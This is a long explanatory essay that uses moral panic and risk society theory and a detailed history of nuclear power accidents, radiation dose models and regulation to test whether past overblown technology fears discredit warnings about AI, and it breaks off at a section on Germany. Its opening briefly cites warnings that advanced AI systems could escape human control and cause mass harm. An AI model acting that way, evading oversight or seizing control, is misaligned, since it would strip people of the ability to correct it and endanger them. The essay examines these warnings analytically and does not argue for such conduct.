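# Nuclear power, genetically modified crops and grey goo: what past overreactions say about fears of AI

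## The argument from past technology fears, and its terms

In the argument from past technology fears, sceptics judge warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) by the record of earlier warnings about other technologies. Some researchers and executives say that advanced AI systems could escape human control and do harm on a very large scale, up to killing everyone. Sceptics reply that people have already been warned that nuclear power would poison continents, that genetically modified (GM) crops would ruin health and ecosystems, and that tiny self-copying machines would consume the living world, a scenario nicknamed "grey goo". Many people now regard all three fears as overblown.

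Sociologists distinguish moral panics, which are brief scares about somebody's bad behaviour, from the long expert disputes over technological hazards that mark what the German sociologist Ulrich Beck called a risk society. Defenders of the AI warnings can use this distinction, because worry about AI looks more like such a dispute than like a moral panic. Whether the resemblance supports the warnings depends on what "moral panic" and "risk society" mean, and on which of several meanings people give to "overblown".

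### Moral panic

Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) popularised the term "moral panic". Cohen had studied the British reaction to seaside skirmishes in the early 1960s between two youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers, and thought it out of all proportion. *Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) divides his account into six steps. A condition, an event or a group of people comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in stereotyped form. Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand against it, accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures, and the authorities find a way of coping or fall back on an old one. Then the condition fades, sinks from view or gets worse. Cohen called the people at the centre of a moral panic "folk devils". Laws often change as a result. After the Mods and Rockers, legislators stiffened a drugs law that was already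 in progress and brought in another on criminal damage.

Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist in 1994. An episode counts as a moral panic if it shows

- concern: people worry more than before about the conduct of some group, and the worry shows up in polls, press coverage or lobbying;
- hostility: they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society;
- consensus: society as a whole, or a sizeable part of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious and that the group is to blame;
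- disproportionality: the concern exceeds what the objective harm would warrant;
- volatility: the episode flares up and dies down quickly.

Critcher's American example is the campaign over missing children in the 1980s. Campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children vanished each year. Congress passed two laws, one for a national system for recording missing persons and one for a national centre. From 1985 journalists attacked the figures, and attention faded.

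The checklist is hard to apply. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, reports a complaint about the first item: researchers who cannot find boycotts, protests or vigilantes tend to count newspaper stories and new laws instead, although journalists and legislators are several steps removed from the public whose fear is in question. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the list also leaves out two things Cohen had in mind: the moral soul-searching that goes with these episodes, and the habit of treating the misconduct as a symptom of something wrong with society.

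A moral panic is by definition disproportionate, so calling a reaction a moral panic already passes judgement on it. Garland notes that people now commonly use the phrase to deflate opponents in arguments about social problems. But the problem behind the reaction may still be real, a point that Critcher reports Cohen insisted on in the introduction to the 2002 edition of his book. Garland's examples vary in how serious the underlying problem was. The Mods and Rockers now look innocuous, street robbery and gun murder much less so, and the ritual satanic abuse of children that alarmed Britain in the early 1990s seems never to have happened, though people went to prison over it.

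### Risk society, and Ungar's contrast

Beck's *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), translated into English as *Risk Society* (1992), argued that industrial societies had first organised themselves around distributing wealth and were now doing so around the hazards of producing it. Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, describes this as a change in what societies distribute. Some people get healthcare, jobs and income and others do not, whereas a nuclear accident threatens everyone. A short reference essay, also titled *Risk Society*, summarises the change as one from "I am hungry" to "I am afraid", and includes radioactivity and genetic engineering among the things that people in rich countries have come to fear.

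Anthony Giddens, the British sociologist most often paired with Beck, considered a wider range of examples. According to *The Rise of Risk*, he liked to begin public lectures by asking what mad cow disease, GM crops, global warming, declining sperm counts and the notion that red wine is good for you have in common. His answer was risk. With every item on his list, ordinary people also depend on scientific experts for knowledge of the danger but do not wholly trust them.

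Burgess (2019) writes in *Environmental Risk Narratives in Historical Perspective* that Beck's thesis became popular after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and that it matched a public mood in which science and government looked like part of the problem. To show how the vocabulary spread, Burgess reports that the phrase "environmental risk" appears 11 times in the archive of the *Guardian* newspaper for the 1950s, 560 times for the 1970s and 2,633 times for the 1990s. He admits that such counts are crude, since earlier writers may have described the same problems in other words.

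In *Moral panic versus the risk society* (2001), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar contrasted the two ideas, arguing that nuclear, chemical and biotechnological hazards had become typical objects of public anxiety and that Cohen's model did not fit them. *Taxonomies of anxiety* (Cavanagh, 2007) divides his contrast into four parts, the clearest of which is blame. A moral panic has a folk devil from the start, but in a dispute over a technological hazard, blame passes from one institution to another. Ungar calls this a foraging process, and the blame tends to settle on the routine practices of a faceless corporate body.

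The origin of the alarm differs too. Powerful people usually define a moral panic and steer it from above, whereas alarm about a technology more often comes from citizens' groups and social movements that accuse the powerful. In the fight over nuclear power, much of the public was hostile to the officials and experts who, in a moral panic, would have told it what to think. Moral panics also draw on a small stock of familiar threats about which respectable people agree. In a dispute over a hazard, experts disagree about whether the thing is dangerous, how dangerous it is and to whom, and they have little prospect of settling the question soon.

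Ungar's last point, about proportion, matters most for AI. Researchers who study moral panics compare the fear with the facts and find the fear too large. Ungar argued that nobody can make this comparison for a technological risk, because the claims are about the future. Beck had gone further. He described risk as a state between trust and disaster, always on the way to becoming real, and held that it does not exist apart from public discussion of it.

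A worry counts as a risk society concern, then, to the extent that it has these features:

- its object is a hazard that technology or industry produces, and the feared harm is physical;
- the harm is often invisible, delayed or indifferent to borders, and may be irreversible;
- experts disagree about it, and their disagreement is technical;
- blame moves among firms, regulators and governments;
- much of the pressure comes from below, against official reassurance;
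- the worry lasts for years or decades, since no remedy settles it.

The qualifier "to the extent that" is needed because the two kinds of scare mix. Cavanagh applied Ungar's scheme to British newspaper coverage of the Internet between 1995 and 2000 and found both patterns in the same stories. The press had a folk devil, the paedophile in the chatroom, but also blamed service providers, pornographers and lax governments. Journalists, police and ministers raised the alarm first, and pressure groups joined later. The coverage combined lurid language with risk statistics, such as the finding that one in five children aged nine to sixteen had used a chatroom. Cavanagh concluded that panic and risk are two ways of framing an anxiety, and that one story can use both. In a 2003 reply to Ungar, Hier expected a risk society to produce more moral panics, not fewer. Thompson (2021), in *Botched Ebola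 Vaccine Trials in Ghana*, cites Béland's more cautious view that researchers have to examine each scare to find out which kind it is.

### From the likeness to credibility

With the terms in place, the defence of the AI warnings runs as follows.

1. Concern about AI has lasted for years, experts argue over it, and it points to a physical hazard.
2. Those are features of a risk society concern, and moral panics lack them.
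3. So concern about AI is not a moral panic.
4. So concern about AI is credible, in the sense that the hazard is likely enough to deserve action.

Cavanagh's study weakens the move to step 3. If the kinds mix, a worry can have every feature on the list above and still carry the exaggeration and the villains of a moral panic. Even if concern about AI has neither, step 4 does not follow. Whether a fear is a moral panic depends on how it arose, who voices it and how they argue, and none of these determines whether a reactor vessel will crack. Nor does calling a fear a moral panic show that it is unfounded, since some moral panics have been responses to serious problems.

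Ungar's contrast gives less help here than it seems to. He held that the question of proportion cannot arise for fears of technology, because nobody can yet check the claims. He did not find that these fears are in proportion to the danger, so his work does not support the step from "not a moral panic" to "credible".

A warning about a technology can be wrong even when it describes a grave physical hazard and educated people join the opposition. This happened in Ghana in May and June 2015, when people objected to a planned Ebola vaccine trial. One group claimed in a press release that the trial would spread the disease because researchers would have to infect healthy volunteers before vaccinating them. In fact, volunteers in a safety trial of that type receive the vaccine and are not given the virus. Thompson found politicians and experts as well as lay people among the objectors, and on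 10 June the health minister suspended all Ebola vaccine trials in the country.

A defender of the inference might instead claim only that a worry with these features is more likely to be sound than one without them, because experts seldom argue for decades about nothing. This is a better argument than the four steps, and it may be right. Whether it is depends on the historical record, because the features are evidence of soundness only if sound worries have them more often than unsound ones do.

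1. Fears of nuclear power, GM crops and grey goo had the features of a risk society concern.
2. Those fears were overblown.
3. So a fear can have the features and be overblown.
4. So the features do not by themselves make concern about AI credible.

This argument is valid, and a single case would be enough for it. Burgess provides some of the evidence for the second premise. He describes a "nuclear catastrophism" in which a story of near-disaster took hold without much evidence and then proved hard to correct, and he traces the European campaign against GM "Frankenfoods" to similar storytelling about the natural and the man-made. He also shows why Ungar's scruple about proportion need not be permanent, since claims about the future can be checked later. Scientists have since studied Chernobyl's health effects, and their estimates can be compared with what newspapers printed in the week of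 the accident.

The sceptic often wants a larger conclusion, that concern about AI is probably overblown too. The four steps do not support it unless most fears of this type are overblown and AI resembles the three examples in whatever made those fears go wrong. The examples cannot show that most such fears are overblown, because they came to mind as cases people already describe that way. The second premise, on which the argument depends most, also uses a word that covers at least four different complaints.

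### What "overblown" can mean

Cavanagh quotes the criminologist Richard Sparks on an assumption that usually goes unstated. To call a fear excessive is to suppose a "hypothetically appropriate level of fear" from which the real one departs. People who call a past fear overblown, or call the response an overreaction, rarely say what level they have in mind. They may be making any of these charges:

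1. The hazard did not exist. Later evidence shows it to be absent or negligible, and the warning was a false alarm.
2. The hazard existed, but those who warned of it exaggerated its probability or its size.
3. The response cost more than it saved, or more exactly, more than the harm that people could reasonably expect it to avert. This is overreaction in the strict sense, and real hazards can provoke it.
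4. The fear was unreasonable on the evidence of its time, whatever anyone found out later.

False alarms, exaggerations, overreactions and unreasonable fears each need a different kind of proof. Physics, toxicology or epidemiology can establish that a fear was a false alarm. Showing exaggeration requires comparing what people claimed with the best later estimate. Showing overreaction requires adding up the harm and expense, including that of whatever people did instead. Showing that a fear was unreasonable requires checking what the fearful could have known at the time. The satanic abuse scare in Britain was a false alarm. The missing-children campaign was an exaggeration, since children do go missing, but far fewer than the campaigners said.

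One of these charges can also be true of a case while the others are false. Suppose a town has an old dam with only fields and an empty warehouse below it. Engineers correctly estimate that the dam has a 1% chance of failing each year and that a failure would cause £20 million of damage. The council takes fright and spends £50 million on a new dam that will last fifty years. The expected damage was £200,000 a year, or about £10 million over the fifty years, so the town spent roughly five times what it could expect to save. The council overreacted, even though the hazard was real, nobody had exaggerated it, and worrying about it was reasonable.

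In a second version of the case, the engineers find a crack, and their best test implies a one-in-four chance that the dam will fail that winter. The council spends £1 million to lower the water. This exposes the face of the dam, and the engineers see that the crack is only in the outer render and the dam is sound. The warning turned out to be a false alarm, and the £1 million bought nothing. Spending it was still a good decision, because the engineers believed what their evidence supported, and a one-in-four chance of losing £20 million is an expected loss of £5 million, five times what the council spent.

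People who argue about nuclear power or GM crops often confuse these charges. Some show that protesters greatly exaggerated a harm, then speak as if the protesters had been foolish or every rule they won had been a waste. Others show that the protesters had good reasons at the time, then speak as if the danger had been real. The difference matters for AI because anyone who decides about it now has only present evidence to go on. If an earlier generation reasoned well and still raised a false alarm, its case is a warning about the limits of foresight. If it ignored what was already known, people deciding about AI can avoid the same mistake.

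### Harms that people prevented

The fact that a feared disaster did not happen does not show that it would not have happened if people had ignored the warning. Before calling a past fear an overreaction, critics therefore need to establish whether the hazard was real and whether people acted on the warning. Together, the answers give four possible outcomes.

| | People acted | People did not act |
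|---|---|---|
| **Hazard real** | The action averts the harm, and little happens that anyone can see | The harm arrives and bears the warning out |
| **Hazard not real** | People pay for protection that they did not need, and no harm follows | The warning fades at little cost, and no harm follows |

Only the top right-hand box ends in a visible disaster, such as the 1966 landslide at Aberfan in Wales. Coal waste slid down a hillside onto the village and its school and killed 144 people. Burgess recounts that the inquiry condemned the Coal Board's men for their "failure to heed clear warnings". Nobody doubts that those warnings were right. Had the Board moved the waste in 1965, the landslide would not have happened, and some villagers might well have complained about the expense.

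The two boxes under "People acted" are hard to tell apart, because in both, people took a warning seriously, spent money or gave something up, and then lived through a few uneventful decades. In the upper box the action prevented harm, while in the lower box there would have been no harm even without it. If the action in the lower box was a rule, it was a regulatory false positive, a restriction on something that strong later evidence shows to have been harmless.

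Treating averted disasters as false alarms can badly distort a count of past warnings. Suppose there are a hundred warnings, fifty of them about real hazards, and society prevents disaster in forty of the real cases. The other ten end in disaster. An observer who counts disasters will conclude that one warning in ten was right, when half were. The error grows as society gets better at responding to real hazards.

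Scholars of moral panic have met the same problem. Critcher lists several reasons why a panic dies away, including that critics discredited the people who started it, or that the controls worked and the trouble declined. A researcher who knows only that the fear has gone cannot tell which of these happened. Garland adds that panics are often hard to separate from rational reactions to an underlying problem. His example is the suspicion and supervision that have grown up around child abuse, a real and serious crime.

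None of this means that everyone who wrongly predicted a disaster can claim it was prevented. The absence of a disaster cannot refute that claim, but other evidence is needed to support it. The best evidence comes from places where people did not act. If one country restricted a product and its neighbour used it freely for twenty years, the neighbour's health records are good evidence of what the restriction prevented. Laboratory tests of the supposed mechanism and near misses also help. The action must also be of a kind that could have worked, which rules out crediting a march that changed no law or reactor design with stopping a meltdown.

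The three technologies differ in how much of this evidence they offer. Farmers in some countries planted GM crops widely while governments elsewhere kept them out, so the outcomes can be compared. Nobody has built the machines that grey goo would require, so there is no outcome to explain. The evidence from nuclear power is harder to interpret because public fear of accidents was part of the reason engineers added safety systems and regulators tightened rules. Critics of that fear now cite the accident record of the plants that were changed in this way.

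## How dangerous nuclear power has been

Opponents of nuclear power made four predictions that people often treat as one. They expected a reactor to melt down and kill thousands, and even small doses of radiation from working plants to cause cancer. They also doubted that anybody could keep the waste safe for thousands of years, and they thought civil reactors would help more countries make nuclear weapons.

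Some of the most frightening figures came from official studies. In 1957 scientists working for the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated reactors, estimated that a worst-case accident might kill 3,400 people. An update in the mid-1960s, which the AEC did not release until 1973, raised the estimate to 45,000 deaths and compared the area at risk to that of Pennsylvania. The best-known warning about routine emissions came from John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC laboratory in California. They calculated around 1970 that if every American received the average dose the rules allowed, 32,000 more Americans would die of cancer each year.

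Scientists measure radiation dose in sieverts (Sv) or, more often, millisieverts (mSv), which are thousandths of a sievert. American documents also use the rem, which is 10 mSv. According to an opinion article, Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), the average American receives about 6.2 mSv a year, half from nature and half from medical imaging. It puts the dose from a chest X-ray at about 0.02 mSv and the added dose from living within a few miles of a nuclear plant at about 0.001 mSv a year. The permitted dose in Gofman and Tamplin's calculation was 1.7 mSv a year.

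### Three accidents

One of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency supply. The containment building, a sealed shell of steel and concrete, kept in nearly all the radioactive material except some xenon and krypton gas. Nobody died, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that about two million people in the area received 0.01 mSv on average, half as much as from a chest X-ray. Epidemiologists later disagreed about whether cancer had risen downwind, but a dose that small could not have caused a noticeable rise.

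Chernobyl was far worse than Three Mile Island. On 26 April 1986, during a badly run test, reactor 4 exploded and then burned for days. The reactor had no American-style containment building, and it released millions of times as much radioactive iodine. Two workers died within hours. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, counted 134 plant staff and emergency workers who developed acute radiation syndrome, 28 of whom died of it. Another 19 of the 134 had died by 2006, from various causes.

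Among the public, the clear damage was to children's thyroid glands. Children drank milk from cows that had grazed on pasture contaminated with radioactive iodine, which the thyroid absorbs. The UN Information Service reported more than 6,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2005 among people exposed as children or adolescents in Belarus, Ukraine and the worst-hit parts of Russia. It called this increase the only evidence of a radiation effect in the general public. Some of these people would have developed the disease anyway, and doctors found more cases because they were looking for them. The Chernobyl Forum (2005), a group of UN agencies and the three governments, thought that radioactive iodine had probably caused a large fraction of the cases. UNSCEAR later estimated that it had caused about a quarter, with a range from 7% to 50%. The disease is usually curable, and Scientific American's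 *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) puts the share of fatal cases at 1 to 2%.

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the backup generators, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. They released roughly a tenth to a fifth as much radioactive iodine and caesium as Chernobyl. Nobody died of radiation sickness. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted a compensation claim that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer, though such claims need less proof than a scientific finding. UNSCEAR concluded in 2021 that radiation had done no identifiable harm to residents' health, and that any future increase in cancer would probably be too small to detect. Doctors have found hundreds of thyroid cancers among young people in the prefecture, which UNSCEAR attributed to very sensitive ultrasound screening. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson of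 Stanford University projected in 2012 that the radiation would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range from 15 to 1,100.

### Why the Chernobyl projections differ

Projections of deaths from Chernobyl cover a much wider range. *The Long-Run Consequences of Chernobyl* (Danzer and Danzer, 2014) cites estimates from 4,000 to almost 200,000. Nobody has counted these deaths individually, and most of the estimates come from a simple multiplication.

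The multiplication depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that even the smallest dose adds some risk. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most governments follow, has put the risk of fatal cancer at 5% per sievert. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* quotes that figure and calls the assumption behind it prudent for planning protection.

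Suppose an accident gives each of 100 million people an extra 1 mSv, about four months of natural background radiation in the United States. The model gives

100,000,000 people × 0.001 Sv × 0.05 deaths per Sv = 5,000 deaths.

About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers. At that rate, 20 million of these people would have died of solid cancers without the accident, and 5,000 more deaths would raise the total by one part in 4,000. Chance alone would typically shift the total by about 4,000 in either direction, and a tiny difference in smoking between the exposed population and the comparison population would shift it further. No study could therefore detect the 5,000 deaths. They could still be real, but the true number could also be zero.

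The same calculation for 200 million Americans receiving 1.7 mSv a year gives 17,000 deaths a year. That is about half Gofman and Tamplin's figure, so their estimate of the risk from radiation was not wildly high. The weak part was the assumption that everyone would receive the permitted dose, since people living near power stations never received anything close to it.

Estimates of the deaths from Chernobyl differ partly because they cover different populations. Nuclear Engineering International's *Consequences for health* breaks the figure of 4,000 down into 47 emergency workers who died in 1986 or later, nine children who died of thyroid cancer, and 3,940 projected cancer deaths. The projection covers only 200,000 recovery workers, 116,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the most contaminated areas. The World Health Organization's upper figure of 9,000, reported in UN News' *UN issues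 landmark health report on Chernobyl* (2006), adds several million people in less contaminated parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues at the WHO's cancer research agency included the rest of Europe and projected 16,000 deaths by 2065. Estimates that include the whole world's population and use a higher risk coefficient range from 30,000 to 60,000.

The estimate near 200,000, which Greenpeace published in 2006, relied on comparing death rates in contaminated and cleaner regions during the 1990s and early 2000s and attributing the excess to Chernobyl. Alcohol, poverty and the collapse of Soviet healthcare were also killing people in those years, at rates that varied by region. Applying the linear model to the measured doses does not produce this number, so someone who accepts the model has no particular reason to accept the estimate.

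### Whether low doses cause cancer

All the larger projections from the model depend on doses at which nobody can see an effect directly. The best evidence comes from the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki since 1950. According to the ICRP's account of the study, which the NRC quotes in a scientific review accompanying a 2026 rule proposal, cancer deaths rise in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, ordinary variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

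Researchers also study nuclear workers, who receive their dose over decades rather than in an instant, as bomb survivors did. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) pooled records of about 310,000 people in France, Britain and the United States who had worn dose badges. Richardson and colleagues reported in 2023 that 28,089 of them had died of solid cancers, and that the death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% confidence interval from 27% to 77%. (For the gamma radiation measured here, a gray is roughly a sievert.) The average worker had accumulated about 21 milligrays, which at that rate would raise the death rate from solid cancers by roughly 1%. Among workers with less than 100 milligrays, the estimated increase per gray was about twice as large, but less precise.

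This finding is evidence against the view that slow exposure is harmless, but it does not settle the question. The researchers had no direct records of smoking, although leaving out lung cancer changed the result only modestly. They also added up each worker's dose over a career, which is the right measure only if a dose spread over many months does the same harm as an equal dose received quickly.

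Critics of the linear model argue that it is the wrong measure because cells repair damaged DNA. According to Reason, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the evidence in July 2025 and found that studies had generally not shown significant harm from doses under 100 mSv delivered slowly. Reason also quotes the Health Physics Society, a professional body, which calls effects in that range "not statistically different from zero". This is weaker evidence against the model than it sounds, because most studies of such doses would be too small to find significant harm even if the model were correct.

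Devanney makes a sharper objection in *Annual radiation limits are biological nonsense and murderously inefficient*. He quotes recent papers on the bomb survivors that found an upward-bending curve, in which each unit of dose does less harm at low doses than at high ones. He also complains that the Idaho report dealt only superficially with people who had received high doses slowly, such as the women who painted watch dials with radium. The curvature is a good reason to think the model overstates risk at low doses, but it does not show that the risk is zero. One of the papers he quotes, from 2017, also found a significant increase in cancer among survivors who had received less than 100 milligrays.

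The NRC accepts that repair and other cell responses complicate the straight line, and that the margin of error at low doses includes no effect. But it cites a 2020 analysis which concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv. Natural background radiation alone gives an American about 200 mSv over a lifetime, so a threshold that low would have to apply to the dose received within some shorter period, and nobody has established what that period is.

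### The American rules under review

This dispute has recently become political. In May 2025, an executive order told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and the requirement, which follows from it, that plants keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) even when they are already within the legal limits. Those limits are 50 mSv a year for a worker and 1 mSv for a member of the public. The NRC had defended the model only four years earlier, when it rejected three petitions from people who believed that low doses might even protect people (The Hindu, *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety*).

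In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the model but drop ALARA, the general duty to reduce doses. It had found no alternative model that experts agreed on and regulators could use. According to Zhang's *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (2026), ALARA would be replaced by specific precautions that begin at fixed levels, such as training for workers who might receive more than 1 mSv in a year and individual monitoring above 5 mSv. The ordinary limits would stay, but plants could ask permission for some workers to receive 100 mSv in one year, provided their total stayed under 250 mSv over five years. Comments closed on 31 August, and the rule could take effect early in 2027, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). In November the NRC completed another rule under the same order, on licensing hearings,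 as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports. It had apparently not completed the radiation rule by early December.

The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, acted sooner, but reports conflict on when. On 13 January, Camacho (2026) reported in *DOE kills radiation safety standard* that the energy secretary had ended the department's use of ALARA. Three days later, a spokesperson told the trade press that nothing had changed (Exchange Monitor, *DOE denies ditching ALARA*, 2026). By July, Fortune (2026) reported that the department had stopped using ALARA.

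The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a law that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and then tells drivers to go as slowly as they reasonably can. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, told NPR that the principle had driven exposure down to very low levels. Without it, he said, firms would lose their incentive to keep exposure that low.

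ALARA could be an overreaction even if the linear model is correct, because the model can be used to calculate what a reduction in dose is worth. Zhang reports that the NRC's example of a reasonable price is $5,200 for each person-rem avoided (one person receiving one rem less, or ten people a tenth of a rem less each). At a risk of 5% per sievert, a person-rem carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal cancer, so the price is $10.4 million for each death prevented, close to what American agencies pay to save a life elsewhere. The NRC notes that companies generally set their own benchmarks well above its figure, and spending above that figure would be an overreaction in the strict sense. The sums may be modest, though, since the NRC estimates in a draft analysis that the whole proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, while warning that it could not quantify everything.

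### What evacuation and worry cost

The evacuation after the Fukushima accident killed far more people than the radiation did. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and authorities in the prefecture have recognised about 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, which resulted from the strain and disruption afterwards rather than from the earthquake or tsunami itself. Most of the dead were old. Some hospital patients died on the journey or in shelters that could not care for them. Nomura and colleagues found in 2013 that the death rate among residents of nursing homes near the plant was 2.7 times as high after evacuation as before. The 2,300 also include people who had lost their homes to the tsunami, so not all of these deaths resulted from fear of radiation.

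The evacuation did prevent some exposure, up to about 50 mSv for adults by UNSCEAR's estimate. If all 150,000 evacuees had avoided that much, which is certainly an overestimate, the evacuation would have prevented 375 cancer deaths under the linear model, most of them decades later. An elderly evacuee who died in 2011 may have lost fewer years of life than a young person who develops cancer in 2040, which somewhat narrows the gap between the evacuation's harm and its benefit. Even so, keeping people away for years and moving frail patients in a hurry both look like overreactions. The order to leave in the first days is easier to defend, because three reactors were out of control and nobody knew how much more radioactive material they would release.

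At Chernobyl the case for moving people was stronger. The Chernobyl Forum concluded that evacuation and other measures had substantially reduced both exposure and harm. But worry did lasting damage there too, among people who had little to fear from the radiation. Danzer and Danzer matched a national survey of Ukrainians with maps of the fallout, based on where each person had lived in 1986. They left out evacuees and clean-up workers, which left 96% of the population, whose extra dose was about half a year's natural background radiation. Twenty years later, people from areas with more fallout were less satisfied with life, more often depressed, and expected to die sooner. They valued the loss at 6 to 8% of Ukraine's GDP each year, a figure that depends heavily on how one converts answers about life satisfaction into money. In their view, the Soviet government made the fear worse by hiding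 the scale of the accident while handing out iodine tablets and testing the milk.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

Every source of power kills some people, so a fair comparison divides deaths by the electricity generated. The most widely used figures come from Hannah Ritchie at the research site Our World in Data. She counts fatal accidents, including those in mining and construction, and deaths from air pollution, but not from climate change. Her fossil-fuel rates come from a 2007 study of European plants. For nuclear power, she counts a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl and about 2,300 from the Fukushima evacuation, and divides them by roughly 97,000 terawatt-hours (TWh), the world's nuclear output since 1965. The evacuation therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the deaths in her nuclear figure.

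Her count for Chernobyl is low because it mostly leaves out projected cancers. The coal figure, however, is mostly projected deaths, which researchers calculate from how much each increase in soot raises the risk of death across a large population. For consistency, the table treats radiation the same way, using the higher Chernobyl estimates in her calculation.

| Source of electricity | Deaths per TWh |
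|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Nuclear, with 200,000 Chernobyl deaths | 2.1 |
| Nuclear, with 60,000 | 0.6 |
| Nuclear, with 9,000 | 0.12 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear, as Ritchie counts it | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The claim that nuclear power is as safe as wind and solar therefore depends on leaving out most of the projected cancers. Even with the Greenpeace figure, coal is more than ten times as deadly as nuclear power. Scientific American also ranks coal as more dangerous, citing a 2010 study by the US National Research Council. If coal plants had replaced America's 104 reactors in 2005, the extra air pollution would have caused thousands of premature deaths every year.

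### The odds of a meltdown

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, or Rasmussen report, was the first thorough attempt to estimate both how often reactors melt down and how many people die when they do. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. His team listed the events that could start an accident at two American plants. For each event, they drew a branching diagram of what would follow if a given pump, valve or operator failed, and multiplied the failure rates along each branch. They estimated one core melt per 20,000 years of a reactor's operation. The summary put the chance that any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 people at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance that a meteorite would.

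In 1978 a review panel found that the report had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The NRC withdrew its support for the summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

The world's power reactors have run for around 20,000 reactor-years, so at Rasmussen's rate about one core melt would be expected. There have been three major accidents, in which five reactors suffered severe core damage, not counting smaller melts at early and experimental reactors. Even if the rate was right, three or more accidents would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Chernobyl's reactor was also of a design that his team had not studied. The United States has had one melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, compared with the quarter of one that his rate implies. The opponents who called the estimate too optimistic were probably right, though the record is not enough to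 establish by how much.

The report did better on consequences. It expected most meltdowns to kill few people or none, as happened at Three Mile Island and, excluding deaths from the evacuation, at Fukushima. It also identified small leaks and operator error as important dangers, and the Three Mile Island accident involved both. Even Chernobyl contaminated only 3,110 square kilometres badly enough to require evacuation, by Scientific American's figure, while the Pennsylvania-sized area in the older AEC scenarios is nearly forty times as large.

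### Waste and weapons

The prediction about waste has not come true so far, but it concerns thousands of years and the industry is about seventy years old. Spent fuel from power stations is stored in pools and steel casks, and there is no good evidence that it has killed any member of the public. The worst waste accident, the explosion of a storage tank in the Urals in 1957, happened at a Soviet weapons plant. Opponents were right that permanent disposal would be difficult, and governments have postponed it. Finland has built a deep repository, but as of 2025 no country had begun permanently burying commercial spent fuel.

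The evidence on whether nuclear power spreads nuclear weapons is mixed. About thirty countries generate nuclear electricity. Nine have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Another political scientist, Matthew Fuhrmann, found that countries that received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and Iran built its enrichment plants as part of what it called a civil programme. Power reactors have contributed less to the spread of weapons than research reactors and enrichment plants have. Governments took the danger seriously enough to have international inspectors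 monitor civil fuel, so the small number of nuclear-armed states does not show that the danger was imaginary.

### Whether fear made reactors safer

The accident record raises the same difficulty, and the most useful evidence comes from places where caution was missing.

In the Soviet Union, no protest movement or independent regulator could challenge the reactor designers. By 1983 the designers knew that inserting the control rods in Chernobyl's type of reactor could briefly increase its power, but they neither fixed the fault before the accident nor properly warned the operators. At Three Mile Island, half the core melted, but it did so inside a containment building and almost no radioactive material escaped. The owner of the Fukushima plant calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but put off acting on the result. The Onagawa plant was nearer the epicentre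 and was hit by a wave about as high as the one at Fukushima, but it stood on higher ground and shut down safely. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion among the company, the regulators and the government.

These cases show that precautions prevented deaths. It is less clear whether public fear produced the precautions. American engineers were putting reactors inside containment buildings in the 1950s, before there was much of a protest movement, because the AEC's own advisers worried about accidents. Public pressure had more to do with later changes. In 1971, after the dispute over Gofman and Tamplin's figures, the AEC proposed to limit the routine radiation exposure of a plant's neighbours to about 0.05 mSv a year, a small fraction of what it had allowed. After Three Mile Island, the most recent meltdown at an American power reactor,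 the NRC demanded better control rooms and operator training, and the companies that ran the plants set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

Some of that effort improved safety a great deal and some very little. A containment building at Chernobyl might have prevented thousands of cancers. Even on the linear model, lowering the dose of 20,000 workers from 2 mSv a year to 1 mSv prevents one death each year.

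## What opposition to nuclear power cost, and how far it caused the decline

When a country closes a reactor or decides against building one, other power stations must supply the electricity. If they burn coal, the people who live near them breathe dirtier air, and some die sooner. Economists have estimated this harm for Germany and Japan after the Fukushima accident, and for the whole world after Chernobyl. It is unclear how much of it to blame on public fear, because the nuclear industry also had other problems. In the United States, its troubles began before any of the three major accidents.

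### Germany after Fukushima

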